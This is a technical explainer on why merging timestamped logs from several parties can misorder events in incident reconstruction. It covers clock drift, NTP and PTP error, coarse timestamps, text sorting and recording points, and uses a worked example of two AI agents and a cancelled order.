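# Ordering events across several parties' logs in incident reconstruction

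## Why sorting the logs by timestamp can give the wrong story

Incident reconstruction is the work of establishing what happened, and in what order, when a system failed or did harm. It relies on logs, the files in which machines record their actions, normally with a timestamp on each entry. In digital forensics, building a single timeline from these entries is called timeline-based event reconstruction, and *SoK* (Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves, 2025) surveys its terminology and methods. The timeline is usually easy to build when one machine wrote all the entries. When the machines belong to different organisations, the investigator receives several files timestamped by different clocks, and sorting the combined entries by time can produce a sequence that never happened.

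### What investigators use the order for

Investigators often need to know who acted first. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of software that detects intrusions on computers, describes an attacker who reads a stored credential on one machine and then uses it to log in to another. Audit records on each machine establish the read and the login. To support the accusation, the investigator must also show that the read came before the login, but the evidence for that order is weaker because the two timestamps come from different clocks.

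Other questions concern who knew what, and when. A clerk has to explain a payment she made after a warning reached her, but not one she made while the warning was still in the post. The files may hold the same entries in both cases.

Even a reliable order of events does not establish what caused a failure. It lets the investigator rule out some candidates, because an effect cannot precede its cause: a fault at 10:05 did not bring down a server at 10:04. But many events precede a failure without contributing to it. The U.S./Canada Power Outage Task Force's *August 14, 2003 Outage Sequence of Events* (2003), issued four weeks after the blackout of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, came with a warning that the timeline was not meant to explain why the blackout happened. Heinzl and Nissl point out that even on a single computer, a program may start a task now and finish it much later,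 so neighbouring log entries may be unrelated and related ones may be far apart.

### Why the logs of several organisations do not supply it

The 2003 investigators took their times from the timestamps on the grid's own data records, mostly to the nearest second. Some timestamps were wrong because the recording computers had become backlogged or because nobody had calibrated the clocks to the national time standard. The Task Force had to work out which timestamps were sound and check the remaining events against those, and it still could not place some events to the exact second. Whole seconds are also too coarse to order every event in a cascade. Three of the listed events, including the loss of a power plant that was carrying 1,265 megawatts and the loss of a transmission line along Lake Erie, have the same timestamp, 4:10:38 p.m., so sorting by timestamp cannot show which happened first.

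The problem arose again nearly twenty-two years later, when continental Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission system operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel in March 2026. According to passages that appear in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), many events occurred within a very short time, and the panel had difficulty determining their exact sequence because not all the data was synchronised accurately enough. Plant owners also told the panel that they had no fault recordings for generating units that had tripped before the blackout. Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, a presentation of the panel's earlier findings, reports significant difficulty in getting good data from several Spanish distribution operators and generating companies. An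 investigator who uses other people's logs therefore depends on the accuracy of their clocks and their willingness to share data, and sorting the logs cannot restore entries that were never made.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools and calling on other systems, create the same situation in ordinary business. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) describes a task that starts with a person in one organisation, passes to an agent hosted by a second organisation, goes on to a model in a third region and ends in a company's internal software. Sharma and Shah ask how an operator could reconstruct the chain from the person's objective to the final effect. No single party sees the whole chain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI incidents in general, whose warning signs are scattered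 among partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers store the inputs and outputs of every component of an agent, together with timestamps and identifiers. These logs would help an investigator a great deal, but a timestamp doesn't show how far the clock that produced it was from the correct time. Incident report forms are even less precise. The European Commission's template asks for the start date, the end date and the date of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues found no formal definition of these and no indication of how precise they should be. An "end date" might be the day the engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

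A timeline can also be wrong when the system is working correctly. In *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems*, Sharma, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a working AI pipeline with each stage on its own computer. They aligned the clocks, then shifted the timestamps of the stage that runs the language model by between 0 and 50 milliseconds (ms). The records stayed consistent with shifts of up to 3 ms. From 5 ms upwards, messages appeared to arrive before they were sent, although the pipeline's outputs stayed correct and its throughput hardly changed.

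Such a small shift was enough, even though the model took hundreds of milliseconds per request, because the researchers compared the time a result left one stage with the time it reached the next. Only the transit time separates those two events, and in this set-up it was a few milliseconds. The threshold is specific to that pipeline, which ran in a single rack of servers, and a slower network would tolerate a larger shift. In other systems too, no alarm goes off, and the fault becomes visible when somebody reads the logs, which in an investigation is after the incident.

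### Clocks, stamps and orders

An *event* is a single occurrence that a log can record, such as an agent sending a message. *UTC* (Coordinated Universal Time) is the international reference time scale, and we treat it as true time here. For example, 10:00 in Paris in winter is 09:00 UTC.

At exactly noon UTC, one clock reads 12:00:00.300 and another reads 11:59:59.900. A clock's *offset* is its reading minus true time, so the offsets here are +300 ms and −100 ms. *Clock skew* is the difference between two clocks' readings at the same instant, here 400 ms. *Clock drift* is the change in a clock's offset over time. If the first clock is 310 ms fast an hour later, it has drifted by 10 ms. All real clocks drift because their oscillators are imperfect.

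Sources use "clock skew" differently. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *Incident-response without NTP*, a guide for a consultant given logs by several teams, uses the term for a clock's closeness to official time, which is the offset as defined above. Two clocks that are each 50 ms from UTC may agree exactly or differ by 100 ms, so anyone given a "skew" figure should ask which clock it was measured against.

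After an incident, the investigator seldom knows what the offset was at the moment that matters. She may have a *clock bound*, the largest offset in either direction that an operator declares or a rule allows for a clock. EU financial rules call this the "maximum divergence" and US rules call it the "tolerance". Both clocks in the example satisfy a bound of ±500 ms. A clock can exceed its declared or required bound, and many systems have no stated bound. Heinzl and Nissl found that current provenance-based detectors, which trace an attack through a graph of which program touched which file, have no stated clock bound, although they use timestamps to put attack steps in sequence.

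*Granularity* is the smallest step in which a log records time, and it is easy to mistake for accuracy. The number of decimal places in a timestamp doesn't show how accurate it is. If the fast clock stamps an event 12:00:00.300417, the timestamp has a granularity of one microsecond but is still three tenths of a second wrong.

The *recording point* is the place in a system where hardware or software applies the timestamp, such as the network card, the application or the log store. If a message arrives at noon and its log entry waits two seconds in a queue, a log store that stamps entries on arrival will record 12:00:02, even if its clock is perfect. Heinzl and Nissl distinguish event time, which a sensor assigns when it detects an action, from observation time, when the record reaches the system that analyses it. Sorting by observation time puts records in the order they arrived, which may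 differ from the order in which the events happened.

A *message edge* links the sending of a message to its receipt and establishes the order of those two events, regardless of their timestamps. If Ben received Anna's email, Anna must have sent it first, even if the arrival time on Ben's computer is a minute earlier than the sending time on Anna's.

Edges of this kind usually give only a *partial order*, which leaves some pairs of events unordered. A *total order* puts every pair in sequence. For example, when two people each post a letter to a third, each letter is posted before it is delivered, but that doesn't establish which was posted first. Leslie Lamport's happened-before relation, from 1978, is a partial order based on message edges and the sequence of events within each machine. Sorting by timestamp always produces a total order, even when the evidence supports only a partial one,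 and the sorted list doesn't show which pairs are ordered by good evidence and which the software placed by accident.

### A cancelled order

In this invented incident, a buyer uses an AI agent, A, and a supplier uses another, B. B places orders by calling an ordering tool, T, which a third organisation runs. Message m1 is A's order request to B, m2 is A's cancellation of that request, and m3 is B's call to T. T executed the order. The buyer objects that it had cancelled, and an investigator obtains the logs of A, B and T. All three logs are in UTC and identify the message that each entry concerns.

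| Log | Granularity | Clock bound | Event | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | milliseconds | ±50 ms | a1: A sends m1 (order request) | 10:00:00.120 |
| A | milliseconds | ±50 ms | a2: A sends m2 (cancellation) | 10:00:00.950 |
| B | whole seconds, truncated | ±100 ms (declared) | b1: B receives m1 | 10:00:00 |
| B | whole seconds, truncated | ±100 ms (declared) | b2: B sends m3 (call to the tool) | 10:00:01 |
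| B | whole seconds, truncated | ±100 ms (declared) | b3: B receives m2 | 10:00:01 |
| T | microseconds | ±1 ms | t1: T puts m3 on a queue | 10:00:00.850000 |
| T | microseconds | ±1 ms | t2: T executes m3 | 10:00:03.400000 |

"Truncated" means that B's software drops fractions of a second rather than rounding, so it logs 10:00:00.999 as 10:00:00. B's log has no sequence numbers, and the labels b2 and b3 do not indicate which event came first.

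The investigator loads the seven entries into one table and sorts. The sorting software treats B's missing decimals as zeros.

| Place | Timestamp as sorted | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00.000000 | b1: B receives the order request |
| 2 | 10:00:00.120000 | a1: A sends the order request |
| 3 | 10:00:00.850000 | t1: T queues B's call |
| 4 | 10:00:00.950000 | a2: A sends the cancellation |
| 5–6 (tie) | 10:00:01.000000 | b2: B sends its call to the tool |
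| 5–6 (tie) | 10:00:01.000000 | b3: B receives the cancellation |
| 7 | 10:00:03.400000 | t2: T executes the order |

To someone who reads the list from the bottom up, starting with the harm, it looks as though A cancelled and B went ahead regardless. T executed the order 2.45 seconds after A had sent the cancellation, and B's call to the tool is also below the cancellation in the list.

At the top of the list, B appears to receive the order request 120 ms before A sends it, and T appears to queue B's call 150 ms before B makes it. Both are impossible, because a message can't arrive before it is sent. Since the list has these two pairs of events in the wrong order, it is poor evidence for the order of a third pair.

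B's clock is involved in both contradictions, but no fixed correction to it can resolve them both. The investigator would have to move B's entries at least 120 ms later to put the receipt of m1 after its sending, but at least 150 ms earlier to put the sending of m3 before T queued it. The errors that the bounds of A and T permit are too small to remove this conflict. The three logs therefore cannot all be right if she reads B's whole-second stamps as exact times.

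The dispute is about the order of b2 and b3, whose log entries carry the same timestamp. Their order in the sorted list therefore depends on the sorting software, which may put whichever entry it loaded first on top. Another program could list them the other way round, which would change the apparent answer to the buyer's complaint.

Investigators have to find out whether B placed the order after receiving the cancellation. If b3 came before b2, B already had the cancellation when it called the tool, and the supplier has to explain why B made the call. If b2 came first, B had already placed the order when the cancellation arrived, and the buyer will ask what could still have stopped it during the 2.55 seconds the call spent in T's queue.

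## How clocks go wrong, and how much error destroys the order

B's operator declares that its clock stays within 100 ms of UTC. Before relying on that figure, an investigator has to ask how fast the clock drifts, where its corrections come from and when the last one arrived.

### Why computer clocks drift

A computer keeps time by counting the oscillations of a small crystal. According to *Azure PTP Accuracy*, a 2025 blog post about timekeeping on cloud servers, a counter in the processor usually rises at a roughly constant rate, and the operating system uses its latest estimate of that rate to convert the count into a time of day. Reading a more authoritative clock each time may take fifty times as long. The time in a log entry is therefore calculated, and any error in the estimated rate makes it increasingly inaccurate until the next correction.

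Engineers give rate errors in parts per million (ppm). A clock that runs 10 ppm fast gains 10 microseconds (µs) every second, or about 0.86 seconds a day. The rate also varies strongly with the temperature of the crystal, as Deshpande, Vogel and colleagues note in *Improving Network Clock Synchronization by Marking Congestion* (2026).

AWS's *Set the time reference on your EC2 instance*, an Amazon cloud manual page, shows two sample readings from May 2026. Without correction, one clock would run 3.7 ppm slow and the other 2.9 ppm fast. If two such clocks were set to the same time and never corrected, they would be 100 ms apart after a little over four hours. Faulty hardware can be much worse. Broadcom's *ESXi fails to sync time with NTP server* describes a server in August 2025 whose rate error exceeded 500 ppm (43 seconds a day), the most that ntpd, a widely used time program, can correct.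 The log shows the clock was off by 1.44 seconds.

Many servers are virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical host), and the host can pause them. Microsoft's *Time sync for Linux VMs in Azure* warns of pauses of up to 30 seconds during maintenance. In its example, a machine stops at 10:00:00 for 28 seconds and still reads 10:00:00 when it resumes. A service on the host then corrects the clock, but anything the machine logs before the correction has a timestamp 28 seconds too early. Moving a running virtual machine to another host also disturbs its clock. *Rethinking Timekeeping for Modern IT Solutions* (VoBa, Ulland and colleagues, 2019) reports jumps in the clock offset after such moves, each lasting about 90 seconds.

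### How a computer gets the time from a server

Most computers correct their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). A client sends a request to a time server, and the two machines record four timestamps between them. T1 is the time when the client sends the request and T4 the time when it receives the reply, both by the client's clock. T2 is the time when the server receives the request and T3 the time when it replies, both by the server's clock. Mills, Martin and colleagues (2010), in *Network Time Protocol Version 4*, specify two calculations:

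offset = ½ × [(T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)]

round-trip delay = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2)

The first bracket in the offset formula is the outward travel time plus the difference between the clocks, and the second is that difference minus the return travel time. If the two journeys take equally long, the travel times cancel. The result is the server's reading minus the client's, so a positive value means the client has to move its clock forward.

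Suppose the server's clock is exactly right, the client's clock is 40 ms behind, and the server takes 1 ms to reply. The table gives each timestamp in milliseconds after noon.

| | 10 ms out, 10 ms back | 18 ms out, 2 ms back |
|---|---|---|
| T1 (client's clock) | 0 | 0 |
| T2 (server's clock) | 50 | 58 |
| T3 (server's clock) | 51 | 59 |
| T4 (client's clock) | 21 | 21 |
| Calculated round-trip delay | 20 | 20 |
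| Calculated offset | 40 | 48 |

The client finds the right correction when the two travel times are equal, but in the unequal case it moves its clock forward by 48 ms and ends up 8 ms fast. The error is half the difference between the travel times. It would be largest if one journey took all 20 ms and the other none, which would make the clock wrong by 10 ms, half the round trip. The client can't detect the error because it measures a 20 ms round trip whether or not the travel times are equal.

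Unequal delays are common. Deshpande and colleagues attribute much of the variation to queues in switches and routers, where time messages wait behind other traffic. VoBa and colleagues found that when two NTP servers measured each other at the same moment, the results almost always contradicted each other, because both servers found the other fast or both found it slow. NTP software reduces the problem by favouring exchanges with short round trips, which leave less room for unequal delays, but it can't remove the error from a route that is always longer in one direction.

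The client can still calculate its maximum error, which Mills and colleagues define as half the total round-trip delay to the primary time source plus an allowance for drift and measurement error, called dispersion. Dispersion typically grows by 15 µs every second until the next update. A client that has received no update for an hour must therefore add 54 ms to its maximum error, which is more than the ±50 ms bound of A's clock.

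AWS's *ClockBound*, an open-source program, does this calculation each time a program requests the time. It adds the outstanding correction, the dispersion and half the round-trip delay, then returns the earliest and latest possible true times. For the first of the two AWS sample readings, the sum is 0.002 + 0.225 + 0.181 ms, or about 0.41 ms. This figure, stored beside each log entry, is much more useful to an investigator than a general declaration made months earlier. It still depends on the time source being accurate and on the clock staying within the drift allowance, which a clock like the one in Broadcom's case would exceed.

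Time servers can also be wrong. An NTP client that uses several servers compares them and discards those that disagree with the majority, but a client with only one server cannot make this check. *BigTime Characterizing Large Time Service Providers* (Huppert, Moura et al., 2026) examined seven large services, including those that Microsoft, Apple and Google set as the default on their users' devices. According to *Big time providers tech report*, the forum post that announced the study, most were accurate, but Microsoft's was out of sync for a period and gave half the test clients a single server address. The study measured accuracy from two places and could reach only some of the sites that Google, Cloudflare and Meta run.

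### What the Precision Time Protocol adds

The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) uses the same arithmetic as NTP but measures more precisely. The network card can timestamp each message as it passes, which keeps operating system delays out of the measurement. Deshpande and colleagues cite an error of at most 8 nanoseconds for ordinary commercial cards. Some switches act as "transparent clocks", which record in each message how long they held it so that the receiver can subtract that time. Others act as "boundary clocks", which synchronise themselves first and then pass the time on.

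This equipment is expensive and works best on a local network that one operator controls. On such networks PTP can be accurate to better than a microsecond, whereas NTP is generally accurate to milliseconds. Both systems often take their time from a satellite receiver, which is within 40 to 100 nanoseconds of UTC. Two organisations that exchange messages over the internet can each run PTP internally, but they can't run it with full hardware support along the route between them.

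Clock accuracy varies widely in practice. Amazon's figures in the table below come from a conference talk by Levinson and Ridoux (2025), *Democratizing and Scaling Accurate Time for Distributed Applications*. Google's figure is the design target given in Google Cloud's *Configure accurate time for Compute Engine VMs*. The other figures are measurements reported in *V-TSN* (2026), for machines synchronised across the public internet, and in *Automated Testbed for Repeatable Evaluation of Ultra-Wideband Localization Performance* (2026), for four devices that used NTP over Wi-Fi.

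| Set-up | Accuracy | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, PTP hardware clock | about 20 µs | error bound |
| Amazon, NTP on the same service | about 80 µs | error bound |
| Google, "accurate time" option | within 1 ms | design target |
| *V-TSN*, public internet | below 200 µs on average, but above 500 µs in up to 6.5% of samples | measured offset |
| NTP over Wi-Fi | within 1.6 ms for 95% of comparisons | measured skew |
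| Azure host clock, early 2025 | 20 to 35 ms in one test, above 70 ms on one machine | measured offset |

Only a bound on the clock error can prove the order of two events. An average of 200 µs is of little use if the disputed event happened when the offset was much larger, as it was in 6.5% of samples. The reliability of these figures also depends on how the offsets were measured. The Wi-Fi researchers checked the clocks independently by triggering all four devices with one electrical signal and comparing the resulting timestamps. The *V-TSN* nodes calculated their offsets from the same network messages that synchronised them, so a constant difference in delay between the two directions would not show up.

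The Azure result shows that a clock labelled "PTP" is not necessarily accurate. Sommars (2025), in *Why does hardware clock (PHC0) not return UTC*, asked on Microsoft's support forum why his virtual machine's default clock was wrong by 10 to 30 ms. In a fuller test, described in *Azure PTP Accuracy*, a machine stayed close to official US time while it used Google's NTP servers, then went 20 to 35 ms out when its owner switched it to Azure's "PTP" clock. Similar patterns appeared in six Azure regions. The post suggests that the virtual machines were reading the clock of the physical host, which was poorly synchronised. Microsoft replied that it offered no guarantee on time synchronisation.

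### Steps and leap seconds

Correcting a clock can itself disturb the order of a log. Under the NTP specification, the software removes an error of less than 125 ms gradually, by running the clock slightly fast or slow. This keeps the entries in sequence, but the clock stays wrong until the adjustment is complete. For a larger error, the software *steps* the clock, changing the reading in a single jump.

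A backward step can reverse the apparent order of events on a single machine. Suppose a clock is 300 ms fast and a program logs an entry at exactly noon, timestamped 12:00:00.300. The time software then steps the clock back by 300 ms. A tenth of a second after the first entry, the program logs another, timestamped 12:00:00.100. Sorting by time puts the second entry first. Time programs differ in when they step the clock. The Microsoft page explains that chrony, another common time program, adjusts gradually by default, and suggests a setting that makes it step the clock when the error exceeds one second. The time program's log should show whether a step occurred near the incident.

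Leap seconds cause a similar problem on a known date. Since 1972, timekeepers have occasionally added a second to UTC to allow for irregularities in the Earth's rotation. Unix systems usually repeat the last second of the day, so two events a second apart can have the same timestamp. To avoid the repeat, some companies *smear* the leap second by slowing their clocks slightly over many hours. Google Cloud's *Configure NTP on a compute instance* describes a smear that runs from twelve hours before the leap second to twelve hours after it.

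If the smear is even, the smeared clock is half a second away from UTC at the leap second and still 83 ms ahead at 10:00 UTC the next morning. Two operators could both report perfectly synchronised clocks at that time and still have logs that disagree by 83 ms. A single company can have both kinds of clock. Amazon's NTP service smears leap seconds but its PTP hardware clock does not, according to AWS's *Precision clock and time synchronization on your EC2 instance*. Both cloud companies tell customers not to mix smeared and unsmeared time sources. The international measurement standards body has decided to abandon leap seconds by 2035, but until then an investigator with logs from around a leap second has to ask each operator which method its clocks used.

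### How far apart two timestamps must be

A bound on a clock's error turns a timestamp into an *uncertainty interval*, the range of true times at which the event could have happened. If a clock is within 50 ms of UTC, an event timestamped 12:00:00.000 happened between 11:59:59.950 and 12:00:00.050.

Let event X have timestamp x from a clock with bound E₁, and let event Y have a later timestamp y from a clock with bound E₂. X happened no later than x + E₁, and Y happened no earlier than y − E₂. X certainly came first if its latest possible time is before Y's earliest:

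x + E₁ < y − E₂, which is the same as y − x > E₁ + E₂

Timestamps alone prove the order of two events only if they differ by more than the sum of the two clocks' error bounds. Coarse timestamps add uncertainty, so the required gap grows by their granularity.

If two clocks are each accurate to within ±50 ms, their timestamps must differ by more than 100 ms to establish which event came first. Suppose event X is timestamped 12:00:00.000 and event Y is timestamped 12:00:00.080. If X's clock was 50 ms slow, X happened at 12:00:00.050. If Y's clock was 50 ms fast, Y happened at 12:00:00.030, which is 20 ms before X even though Y has the later timestamp.

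If every error within the bounds were equally likely and the two clocks' errors were unrelated, there would be about a 2% chance that an 80 ms gap had the order backwards. But a bound doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A clock whose network path is slower in one direction can be wrong by the same amount for months, and so can both clocks if they use the same faulty server. "Probably first" may be enough for an engineer deciding where to look next, but not for an investigator who has to say whether a party acted after a warning.

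In the cancelled order, A sent its cancellation at 10:00:00.950 and T executed the order at 10:00:03.400. The gap of 2,450 ms is larger than the sum of their error bounds, 50 ms and 1 ms, so by the rule the buyer is right that it sent the cancellation before T executed the order. This doesn't settle whether B had received the cancellation when it called the tool.

A small gap is enough to order two events on the same clock if nobody stepped the clock in between. The clock's offset affects both timestamps almost equally and cancels out, so requiring a gap of twice the error bound would be too strict.

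Databases that keep copies of data in several places also have to order events timestamped by different clocks. YugabyteDB used to assume that clocks could differ by up to 500 ms. Levinson and Ridoux report that, in a test with a simulated workload, it had to retry a thousandth as many transactions once it could read the actual error bound from Amazon's servers.

### What a few milliseconds did to an AI pipeline

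Clock error is easiest to notice when one party sends a message to another, because the investigator already knows that the sending came before the receipt. The apparent travel time, which is the receipt timestamp minus the sending timestamp, equals the real travel time plus the receiver's clock offset minus the sender's. If the sender's clock is ahead of the receiver's by more than the real travel time, the apparent travel time is negative and the message appears to arrive before it was sent. According to Levinson and Ridoux, the trading firm Flow Traders had measured network travel times as low as −56 µs before it changed its time source.

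If the sender's clock is behind the receiver's, the message only appears to have taken longer to arrive than it did. Because the logs show nothing impossible, the error is likely to go unnoticed.

Sharma and colleagues found impossible orderings at 5 ms of skew but none at 3 ms. Their pipeline had five stages: producing requests, preparing them, running a language model, processing the output and monitoring. The pattern was the same whether the stages passed messages through an intermediate server, using Kafka, or directly to each other, using ZeroMQ.

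Before each run the researchers set all the clocks by hand to within a millisecond of each other and switched off automatic synchronisation, because in early runs the automatic services had undone the manual corrections and some servers had ended up more than 600 ms from the reference clock. That is over a hundred times the skew at which the impossible orderings appeared.

The team then added 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 or 50 ms to the timestamps of the language-model stage and counted "negative spans", the cases where the timestamps implied an impossible order. A negative span does not mean that a request failed.

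According to Sharma and colleagues, timestamps give a safe order only while the largest clock error between two stages is smaller than the shortest time between linked events. They estimated that shortest time as the smallest positive gap they saw with no added skew. Because it varies with scheduling and buffering, they recommend setting alarms well below the typical gap. This condition for safe ordering agrees with the sum-of-bounds rule, since the skew between two clocks can't exceed the sum of their bounds. To guarantee a skew of no more than 3 ms, an operator would have to keep each clock within 1.5 ms of UTC.

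Queuing does not explain the negative spans, because waiting in a queue can only lengthen the gap between sending and receipt. The spans also persisted when the researchers repeated the test with requests arriving well below the rate the model could handle, to avoid a backlog. A backlog can even hide a clock error by making the apparent travel time positive again.

In longer runs the contradictions sometimes became rarer or stopped, although nobody had removed the added skew. Sharma and colleagues think the clocks drifted relative to each other, which partly cancelled the skew. This is plausible, because with synchronisation off, two clocks with the rates in Amazon's sample readings would drift 2 ms apart in about five minutes. But the paper reports no drift measurements from those runs, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

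The recovery also affects the researchers' proposed alarm. Their "causality health" signal is 1 if the last 30 seconds contain no negative spans and 0 otherwise. When it is 0, they suggest that the system stop relying on timestamps and perhaps hold back automated actions. A 0 is strong evidence that something is wrong, but a 1 is much weaker evidence that the order is right, because it shows only that no linked pair of events came out backwards. With 3 ms of skew the signal stayed at 1 throughout, yet two unconnected events 2 ms apart could still have appeared in the wrong order. This matters because disputes between organisations are often about unconnected events.

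The researchers tested no clock skew between 3 and 5 ms, so the change could be sudden or gradual within that range. They altered the timestamps in the application, not the operating system's clock, which isolates the effect of skew but doesn't reproduce everything a faulty clock might do. Some later runs had different lengths, so the researchers advise against comparing the runs' totals. The model also finished its output before sending it. The researchers expect that sending each word as it is produced would shorten the gaps between events and make their order easier to disrupt.

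Messages between organisations usually take longer than messages within one rack, but not always by much. The Azure machine in the 2025 test could get a reply from Google's time servers within 5 ms, so a message took about 2.5 ms each way if both directions took equally long. The machine's clock was wrong by at least 20 ms when it was synchronised to the host. If an agent on that machine had exchanged messages with one in Google's data centre, the logs could have shown replies arriving before they were sent.

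## Coarse timestamps, recording points and queues

Much of the disorder in merged logs comes from how precisely the software records the time, where in the machine it reads the clock, and how long messages wait before anyone acts on them, rather than from clock error. B sent its call to the tool and received the cancellation within the same second of its clock, but its software dropped fractions of a second, so a perfect clock would not have settled the dispute over B's log.

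### What a whole-second timestamp covers

A truncated timestamp of 12:00:00 means the time was somewhere in the second that starts at 12:00:00. Software that rounds to the nearest second writes 12:00:00 for anything from 11:59:59.500 to just under 12:00:00.500. An investigator who doesn't know which method the software used has to allow for a combined range of a second and a half.

Coarse timestamps are most misleading when mixed with fine ones. Suppose agent P logs in milliseconds, agent Q truncates its timestamps to whole seconds, and both clocks are perfect. P sends Q a message at 12:00:00.700, and it arrives 50 ms later. Q logs 12:00:00, which the sorting software reads as 12:00:00.000, so the message appears to arrive 700 ms before P sent it. The software orders such a pair correctly only if a new second begins during the 50 ms, which happens 5% of the time if messages are sent at random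 points within the second.

The table shows how often the sort reverses two events that are really 50 ms apart.

| Real order | Q truncates | Q rounds |
|---|---|---|
| P's event first | 95% | 45% |
| Q's event first | 0% | 45% |

Truncation only moves Q's entries earlier, by half a second on average. Q therefore appears to have received a warning earlier than it did, which harms Q, and to have passed it on earlier, which helps Q. Rounding removes this bias but produces false reversals in both directions.

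The sum-of-bounds rule for proving that X came before Y therefore gains a term. If X's log truncates to steps of g, X may have happened almost g later than its timestamp x, so X certainly came first if

y − x ≥ g + E₁ + E₂

If both logs truncate their timestamps, only the granularity of the earlier entry affects whether the order is certain. With perfect clocks, a millisecond entry at 12:00:00.700 certainly precedes a whole-second entry at 12:00:01, although the gap is only 300 ms. A whole-second entry at 12:00:00 might not precede a millisecond entry at 12:00:00.700, because it could have been recorded at any point in that second.

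In the cancelled order, truncation explains one of the two impossible pairs. B's timestamp for receiving the order request, 10:00:00, covers any clock reading from then until just before 10:00:01, so B could easily have received the request after A sent it at 10:00:00.120. Truncation can't explain the other pair, in which B logged sending a call at 10:00:01 but T queued it at 10:00:00.850, because truncation never makes a timestamp later than the clock reading. Either B's clock was ahead of T's, or B's software read the clock after sending the call.

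### Lost decimals, missing time zones and text sorting

Many tools sort timestamps as text, character by character. According to Klyne and Newman's *Date and Time on the Internet* (2002), the standard that defines the usual internet timestamp format, this works only if all the timestamps are in the same time zone, with the zone written the same way, and have the same number of decimal places.

The three logs of the cancelled order do not meet the last condition. Suppose each timestamp ends in Z, the standard's sign for UTC. A's "10:00:00.950Z" and B's "10:00:00Z" first differ after the seconds, where A has a full stop and B has a Z. The usual character codes put a full stop before letters, so the sort moves B's receipt of the order request from first place in the list to fourth. B's receipt then comes after A's cancellation and after T's entry for queuing the call that the request led to.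 The numerical sort had put B's receipt too early.

A single program can cause the same trouble. A bug report by arussellsaw (2017) says that one of the standard timestamp formats in the Go programming language drops trailing zeros. An event half a second after noon becomes "12:00:00.5Z", which sorts as text after "12:00:00.512Z". A user of the database library System.Data.SQLite (2017), who stored thousands of records a second and timestamped each one to sort them later, reported to its makers that the library had removed the trailing zeros.

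Tools also lose decimals without visibly changing the log. The database SQLite, which investigators may well use to merge files, accepts timestamps with any number of decimals, but Medcalf (2022) explains on the SQLite user forum that its date functions round them to milliseconds. T's microsecond timestamps would remain intact as stored text, but two events 0.2 ms apart could tie in a sort that used those functions.

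Zeros that software adds to a timestamp are harder to notice than zeros it leaves out. In *Log timestamp accuracy*, a question on a Microsoft forum, lfk73 (2019) quoted two entries from the same cloud security log, timestamped 23:50:12.0098591 and 23:52:20.0000000. A clock that recorded seven decimals would produce seven zeros about once in ten million entries, so the second timestamp almost certainly came from a whole-second source and software padded it later. An investigator can check for padding by counting how many timestamps in a log end in zeros.

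Time zones cause much larger errors, which are usually easier to spot. Klyne and Newman give 18:50:00-04:00 as the same instant as 22:50:00Z, yet a text sort would put it before an event at 19:00:00Z, which happened almost four hours earlier. Some logs give local time with no zone. According to Secureworks' *Event Time*, a manual page for a platform that collects security logs, the platform treats such timestamps as UTC. Every entry in a log written in Paris in winter would then appear an hour late. The entries would still be in the correct order, so the error would show only when the log was compared with another party's.

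### What security standards require

Most general security standards give little guidance on how fine or accurate a timestamp should be. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used catalogue of security controls, in which control AU-8 covers timestamps. As reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AU-08 Time Stamps*, the control requires UTC, or local time with a known relation to UTC, and leaves each organisation to set the "granularity of time measurement".

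NIST's explanation of that phrase is confusing because it defines granularity as a bound on clock error, meaning how closely the system's clock agrees with a reference clock (for instance, within tens or hundreds of milliseconds). If an organisation fills in "one millisecond", an outsider can't tell whether it means that its logs have three decimals or that its clocks are right to a thousandth of a second.

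myctrl.tools' *AU-8 Time Stamps*, which lists the control's settings for US defence cloud systems, gives a value of one second, taken from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Suppose two organisations read this as generously as possible, with truncated whole-second timestamps and clocks within one second of UTC. By the formula above, their entries would have to be three seconds apart to prove an order. Tarleton State University's *AU-8* fills in no figure and mentions only "an acceptable degree of accuracy".

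For a time, civilian agencies of the US government had a stricter rule. *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), a memorandum from the White House budget office, required three decimal places in every log timestamp. Agencies had to convert records in other formats before loading them into their analysis systems. Converting a whole-second timestamp adds three zeros, which makes it look a thousand times more precise than it is.

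The budget office rescinded that memorandum in May 2026. Its replacement, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), calls for a "consistently accurate timestamp" and a traceable time source, but doesn't specify the number of decimal places or the maximum error. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* (ASD's ACSC), guidance from security agencies in nine countries, describes millisecond granularity as "ideal" and recommends UTC.

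One-second timestamps are precise enough for following an intruder who spends days inside a network, but too coarse for ordering messages that software agents exchange within the same second. An organisation can comply fully with AU-8 and still be unable to order those messages from its logs.

### Where in the machine the timestamp comes from

Hardware or software could timestamp a request at several points on its way from one organisation to another. EU guidance for trading firms, as listed in Better Regulation's *Guidelines on clock synchronisation*, has a heading for "Application, host and wire timestamps", and a central log store could add another timestamp. The times below are invented and assume that every clock is exact.

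| What happens | Time after noon |
|---|---|
| P's application hands the request to its operating system | 0 ms |
| P's network card sends it | 4 ms |
| Q's network card receives it | 6 ms |
| Q's operating system has it ready for the application | 7 ms |
| Q's application, which was busy, reads it | 40 ms |
| P's log store receives P's log entry | 300 ms |
| Q's log store receives Q's log entry | 900 ms |

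The request spent 2 ms on the network. The two applications' timestamps are 40 ms apart, so someone comparing them may blame the network for the 38 ms that the request spent inside the two computers. The log stores' timestamps are 600 ms apart. If P provides times from its log store and Q provides times from its network card, the request appears to arrive 294 ms before P sent it.

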